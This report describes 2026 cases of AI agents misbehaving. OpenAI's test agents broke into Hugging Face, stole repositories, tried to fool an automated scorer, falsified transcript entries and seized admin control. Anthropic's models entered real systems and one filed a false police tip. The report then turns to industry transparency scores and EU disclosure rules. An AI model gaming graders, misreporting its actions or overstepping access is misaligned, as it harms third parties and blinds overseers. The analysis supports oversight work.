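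OpenAI did not know at first that the agents were its own. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

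This match is the best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because each company kept its records independently of the other. On its own, Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not noticed that they were attacking anyone.

OpenAI was slower to publish the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that it had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face released a timeline four days later. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised the timeline's detail and noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how the agents got out of their test environment. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another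 AI safety non-profit, published a 91-page investigation of the agents' behaviour.

### What each report added

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs, and agents' logs recovered from an outside server | OpenAI's systems, training records and the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' messages to one another |
| Period | 9–13 July | May to late July | Mostly 7–13 July |
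| Measure of scale | About 17,600 actions recovered | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack |
| Main motive | To steal the test's solutions | To find the test's solutions | To learn how the test's scorer worked |

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own logs. It found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and some technical records of searches. OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The two statements are compatible because the repositories belonged to Hugging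 Face, not its customers, but a reader who saw only the sentence about customers would underestimate the break-in.

The most valuable part of OpenAI's report covers the weeks before the attack, which no outsider could have reconstructed. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator control of the store. It took the store offline, made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

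Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it published the dates and the decision of 27 June, so readers can reach the harsher conclusion themselves. They can't tell whether OpenAI missed or left out other warnings.

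*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents assigned work to others, and some took risks with their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

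### Disagreements about motive and scale

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions instead of doing the exercises, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about an automated scorer, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them if they had not found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check.

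The outside team's explanation is the best supported. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but little of their reasoning, and the five datasets the agents read would have interested them under either explanation. OpenAI had all the evidence the outside team had and says the team's work informed its own analysis, so it's less clear why OpenAI's report stressed the search for solutions. The accounts may differ partly in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes agents trying to deceive the automated grader. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that its earlier coverage had repeated the story about stolen answers.

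The agents' motive affects what a company should fix. If they are only trying to get the answers, the company can store those somewhere safer. But if they already have the answers and are trying to look honest, they are a danger to anyone who relies on the records of their work.

The three measures of scale don't conflict, because they count different things. But Hugging Face seems to have recovered only part of the activity. Its 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, very few for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Many of the 700 may also have done little. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, so most never joined the message board.

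A more serious discrepancy concerns altered records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small, obvious tests in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave the investigators. OpenAI could easily clarify this, and should, because future investigators will depend on the same kind of transcript.

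The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that none of its models has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Even if only 30% are impossible, OpenAI's models have been marked correct on about 70 tasks that they could not have solved as intended. The creators' estimate may be too high, or some of the recorded successes may be undetected cheating.

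### What OpenAI left out

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared the reports for Fortune and noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her question about it. Its report also contains no code and leaves out the agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier. The report quotes a short note from May, in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file, and includes an invented message as an illustration. Hugging Face's report is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems.

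The outside team filled some of these gaps. It reported that the agents had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agents thought OpenAI wanted them to find another way. The private version of the team's report quoted more than a hundred extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

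The period after the attack on Hugging Face got much less scrutiny. OpenAI reported that by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. The outside team could not investigate this because its review period ended on 13 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence did not rule out that agents had set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had.

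No outsider has published a check of OpenAI's claims about its commercial products, either. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. It also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. These claims matter to customers and may well be right. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI's usual cybersecurity filters would have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside their remit. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's lawyers, and only OpenAI has reported its conclusions.

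### The terms of the outside investigation

METR had described what a proper investigation would need in late July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. The access METR got was narrower:

| What METR said investigators should be able to do | What the team could do at OpenAI |
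|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | Read about 1,300, most of them missing a small part |
| Interview staff | Speak in some depth to nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the agreement |

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training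 had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The team tried to agree on wording to tell readers where information had been redacted and that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, as METR had done in its earlier pilot. The team also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

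The original agreement allowed the team only two days on site. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler and broader method. Wijk and colleagues say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. Under the original terms, they would have had to publish a much weaker report.

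### How far the team could check its evidence

Wijk and colleagues received their evidence from OpenAI, the company they were investigating, so they needed to know whether anything was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. It would therefore have been hard for OpenAI to withhold many transcripts without leaving messages that the team couldn't trace. But the messages also came from OpenAI, so this test could not detect whether an agent's messages and transcript had both been removed. Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs, which OpenAI did not control, would be a better test.

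The team could not read all this material in six days, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model's analysis also tended to favour the agents it was studying, and it described one agent's plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The team found no case in which the model had lied to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

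OpenAI was investigating the attack with a model that had taken part in it. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied about 5% of the participating agents, and had shown that it would help other agents do things it had identified as out of bounds. A different model could have checked at least a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's work. Hugging Face had already used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for its own investigation, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so OpenAI could have run it on its own computers without sending the transcripts to a competitor.

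These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The evidence for the message board, the rough number of agents and the falsified entries depends little on a model's judgement, and the researchers could look at examples themselves. The researchers' explanation of why hundreds of agents joined in depends much more on which extracts the model selected. The finding about the agents' motive falls between the two. The agents stated their motive many times in their messages and reasoning, and at least one had confirmed that the answers they could generate were correct.

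### Was the investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own investigation, answering questions openly at a busy time, and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also thought it important not to discourage companies from sharing such evidence voluntarily. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail.

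Critics replied that nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates, had to approve the questions, supplied the evidence and could remove facts from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Yet it could tell the public that independent researchers had examined the incident. Some critics wanted investigators with powers like those of plane crash investigators, an idea that also appears in proposals for a federal investigator.

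The critics are right about the terms, and the researchers largely agree with them about the pressure. The researchers admit that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't see which criticisms the team softened, though it could have published a list of the changes it made after OpenAI's comments.

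However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its power to impose its own version of events. It read the draft and still let the team publish a motive that differed from OpenAI's account, evidence of falsified transcripts, and the fact that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. The scope limited what the team could publish more than the redactions did. Even a fearless team with full control of its text would have had nothing to publish about 14 July, or about why OpenAI let the tests continue in June.

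### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September 2026, and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

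Anthropic blamed the configuration only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. The owners of the affected systems may be able to confirm what happened, but judging whether a model ignored evidence or hid its actions requires its transcripts. Unless Anthropic shows those to somebody else, outsiders have to take both findings on trust. UK government testers reported a separate incident, so the public did not depend on Anthropic to disclose that one.

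In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less dramatic cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

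One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Luckily for Anthropic, the tip had been marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. If a detective had followed it, the police would not have known for those two months that it came from an AI model.

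The delay also shows the risk of relying on victims to reveal incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days because it had monitoring designed to detect intruders, but a police department that receives a false tip has little reason to suspect an AI company's test. Small incidents like this one may be discovered only if the company searches its own records. A company that searches harder will have more incidents to report, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that its models behave worse than a competitor's.

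### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In one section of its risk report, it claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR assessed this section in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October.

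METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A customer who heard only that METR agreed would miss this difference, which matters for future models. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when a stronger model arrives, but if the risk is low because current models lack the ability, the next model could raise it.

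METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement with the report's conclusion is only limited reassurance. Suppose readers initially think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and METR never raises a false alarm. METR's agreement should lower their estimate to about 2% if it would miss one high-risk case in ten, but only to about 13% if it would miss six in ten. METR has not said how often it would miss a high-risk case, and probably nobody could calculate that.

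METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of behaviour that monitors missed could show others what to try. But, as in the models of selective reporting, the published evidence made the company look better than the full evidence did. Because METR said that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, readers can lower their opinion of it without seeing them. They could not do this if METR had said only that Anthropic had removed something important.

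### Checking an argument and checking the records

METR mainly assessed a written argument at Anthropic, with some extra evidence, while at OpenAI its staff worked from raw records and wrote their own account.

A reviewer can notice that an argument's conclusion doesn't follow, or that it follows for a different reason, as METR did with Anthropic. This takes much less material than a full investigation, and the reviewer can consider the company's safeguards as a whole. But the company decides which facts go into the argument. A reviewer with only OpenAI's report would have had little reason to doubt that the agents were looking for solutions. The outside team learned otherwise because it could read what the agents had written to one another.

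Three people needed six days and $400,000 worth of computing to study raw records of roughly one week of activity, and they still had to trust a model's summaries for much of it. No outside group could examine every part of a company's work this way. The records also don't show whether the company has drawn the right lessons, and at OpenAI the team had no mandate to look into that.

The two kinds of check would work better together. A reviewer could read the company's argument, choose the claims that matter most and ask for the records behind a random sample of them. The company would then have to be careful with every claim, because it wouldn't know which ones the reviewer would test. OpenAI could have started by showing its draft to Wijk and colleagues, who had already found the 96 altered transcripts and could have asked what OpenAI meant by saying that no such attempt had affected its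 logs.

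## How much evaluation evidence companies publish

Researchers comparing companies across the industry can't investigate every one as closely as METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI, so they count what each company has published.

### A transparency score out of 100

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model. The questions cover how the company built, tested and released the model, and what happens once people use it. Each satisfactory answer earns a point. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

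The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but most of the questions had changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions the same, wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest, in some cases to make them stricter. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the lower average as a decline in transparency.

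The set of companies scored changed too. Four newcomers averaged about 22 points, while the nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Examples like this are better evidence of a decline in transparency than the 17-point drop, though they don't show how large the decline was.

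IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged about 54, or 47 without IBM, compared with about 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Taking part probably raises a company's score, because its employees know where to find information and can release some of it for the first time in the report. But companies with more to disclose may also be more willing to take part. Anthropic didn't submit a report and still scored higher than four of the seven companies that did.

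The questions about testing show a sharper pattern than the totals:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How much the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
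| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |

If a test overlaps with the training data, a model may have been trained on the answers. No company published enough for readers to judge how much this had inflated its models' scores.

Companies that behave very differently can get the same score on a yes-or-no question. As the question about risk tests is worded, a company that published its results a month after launch would get a zero, just like one that never tested. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. The table covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and newer models have since replaced them.

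### Evidence about social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers more models but fewer subjects. It scores 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for detail on seven topics. Each document got 0 on a topic if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 if readers could understand what the evaluators had done.

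Developers scored 0.77 on average, or about 0.56 in their release reports alone, while outsiders scored 2.64. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, along with some leaderboards. A paper found by searching for studies of bias is unlikely to score 0 on bias, but a developer's report scores 0 on every topic it omits. The averages therefore show that developers often omit these topics, but are weaker evidence about who writes the better report on a topic both cover.

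Outsiders cannot fill every gap in what companies publish. They can test a chatbot for stereotypes by asking it thousands of questions, but they can't learn from its answers what the company paid the people who labelled its training data. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered the treatment of such workers, and outside studies rarely did.

Combining the quarterly averages for developers' release reports gives these yearly scores, out of 3:

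| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Data and moderation workers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

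Environmental reporting shows the clearest decline. The mix of developers changed over these years, and the figures for 2022 cover only 17 models, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. The overall trend for bias is less certain, because the average rose to 1.1 in the last quarter of the study, higher than in any full year in the table.

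### Why companies leave things out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. One said that companies run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by law. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Some gave practical reasons, including a shortage of staff and a lack of good methods for measuring effects on privacy or workers.

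Wan and colleagues suggest other motives for withholding information. Copyright lawsuits give a company reason to say little about its training data, and rivals could learn from details of its computing. A company also has more reason to publish capability results, which help sell a model, than risk results, which could help someone sue the company.

The reasons companies gave for not taking part in the index are weaker. One said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Another said its team was too busy. IBM shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but it may have had less to protect. It put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, far less than the largest developers spend.

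Readers also can't tell from a count whether a missing result was bad. The company may have hidden it, never run the test, or had a contract that stopped an outside evaluator from publishing it. Sometimes the test would have had little point. Dhar and colleagues had nothing to enter under safety when they filled in their proposed reporting form for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so a missing safety score matters less than it would for a chatbot.

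Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored the level of detail reported but did not judge the quality of the evaluations, so a full description of a badly designed test could get a high score of 3.

### Published scores without their settings

Even when a company publishes a score, readers may not know how the company produced it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. They found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one of a few basic settings needed to run the test again. The settings usually missing were the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary.

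This standard is strict because a single omission counts as a failure, but it requires only modest detail and doesn't cover the tester's hardware, for example. The researchers collected much of the data automatically from other databases and leaderboards, so some settings counted as missing may appear in documents they didn't collect.

The comparison between developers and outsiders is more useful because it covers the same models and tests. The collection had results from both groups for 180 pairs of a model and a test. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 17% of them on average, so neither group made its work easy to repeat.

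Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings might explain many of these disagreements, but nobody can tell without knowing what the settings were.

Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on safety tests, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. The lower share for safety could simply mean that developers publish few safety scores. Stanford HAI reports that the makers of leading models rarely publish results on standard tests of fairness, safety and similar subjects.

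### Why safety grades disagree

Some groups go beyond counting and grade the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

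Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The researchers calculated that a company could score 54% by copying the best existing commitment on each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new commitments.

The researchers took the promises in each framework at face value. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI disclosed this, and readers can check the published reasons for every score.

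The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on a much wider range of evidence. The institute's staff collected material on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert could weight the indicators freely. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

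Five companies appear in all three assessments:

| Company | Place in the 2025 transparency index, out of 13 | Safety framework score | Future of Life Institute score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4th | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 5th | 20% | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 7th | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 9th | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Joint last | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic scores highest of the five companies in every column and xAI scores lowest. The order of the other three depends on what the graders assessed. Meta narrowly beats Google on frameworks because its document describes specific threats and makes firmer commitments about monitoring. The institute's experts also considered Google's safety research and tests, and put it well ahead of Meta. Both results are valid, but neither is a reliable guide to which company has published more test results.

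The agreement about Anthropic and xAI is also less independent than it looks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, although its own experts did the grading.

The category name "information sharing" can also mislead, because the grade covers more than what a company publishes. The ten indicators behind Anthropic's B+ include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The experts had other serious complaints about xAI, including sexual images of minors made with its chatbot Grok, so the missing survey may explain only a little of the fall.

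The institute reports that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial measures how much more harm people could do with the model's help than without it. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' own reports are true, so a good grade doesn't mean anyone has verified the evidence.

### Twenty-seven versions and one public score

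None of these counts can reveal a result that a company saw and discarded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer from an anonymous pair. The votes determine a public ranking of models. The ranking reflects capability and popularity, not safety, so the study doesn't show that companies hide bad safety results.

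According to the researchers' account, which Willison quotes, the study began after they submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that the site seemed to show it to visitors less often than commercial models. In November 2024 they asked why, and learned that a few companies were privately testing several versions of a model. Cohere, which makes Aya Expanse, had an interest in the outcome because it competes with those companies.

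"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, examined two million comparisons involving 243 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a small group of companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

How much this helps a company is disputed. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the scores differed by 17 points. If that gap is typical, the best of ten identical copies would score about 23 points above its true level, and the best of 27 about 30 points above. Gains of that size could change the order of closely ranked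 models, but they are far smaller than 100 points. However, one pair of copies is weak evidence, and real versions differ in quality as well as luck.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomes some of the recommendations but argues that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck, as a retest would, but they don't help if the company chose a version because its style pleases the site's visitors. Readers also can't learn from them how many versions the company tried.

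Arena, as the site is now called, had counted votes from the start of private testing and listed a model once it had 2,000 votes. In its reply, it promised to mark retired models clearly and to state openly that every company may test several versions before release. It published an updated policy on 27 May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). The promised rule makes private testing fairer between companies, but they can still withhold the scores of rejected versions.

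The researchers could count these private versions because the companies had tested them on one public website, where the models appeared under false names. Companies run most of their safety tests on their own computers, where outsiders can't count the rejected versions.

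## Laws and proposals on disclosure and outside checks

A government can order a company to hand over safety test results that outsiders never see. The European Union and California require AI developers to disclose some of their evidence about the most serious risks, and New York will from January 2027. The EU requires much more detail than the two states, but most of it goes only to a regulator.

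### When Europe requires an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do this. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

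Under the code, independent outside evaluators must test a new model before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or that predates the code. It can also skip it if it searched for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases it must justify the omission to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

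Under the code, an evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management. The code sets no threshold for how much paid work would create such dependence. The company must give evaluators suitable access, which may include the model's internal workings, a version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. It must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, which helps evaluators keep a test secret enough to reuse.

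The code protects publication most strongly after a model is released. Companies must then give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, and may not sue them or cut off their access for testing it or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

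This is close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024, but it appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria. The code also doesn't apply the 30-day limit to tests before release. OpenAI's published contract terms for those tests set no deadline for its consent.

### What the AI Office sees

By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a report on it, with nothing blacked out except where national security law requires it. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. A company could still argue that results from a version it rejected are irrelevant to the one it released.

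The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it can't show only its best transcripts. But if a model fails in 5% of its answers, five random samples will include a failure only 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would include at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

The company has to attach any available reports by its outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. Such an agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the file, even though the company must still report the relevant results.

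The public gets much less information. A company must publish a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the code doesn't require the company to include the outside evaluators' conclusions.

Incident reports also go to the authorities, not to the public. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face on 19 July 2026, so under the code it would have had until 24 July to report the breach.

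### The first European inquiries

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussion isn't enough.

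The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests for information covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

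Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The exemption seems less likely to apply to the few that ran on a commercial product. The code covers development before release, but because it is voluntary, it can't extend the Act's scope.

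If the European Commission tests a model itself, it can get better access than any evaluator has negotiated. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand everything an employee can access and more, including source code and model weights. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would show what the Commission's testers are doing.

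When the Commission appoints outside experts for this work, it must consider whether they have had a contract with that developer or any other in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it counts against many of the most experienced people, who gained their experience by working with developers.

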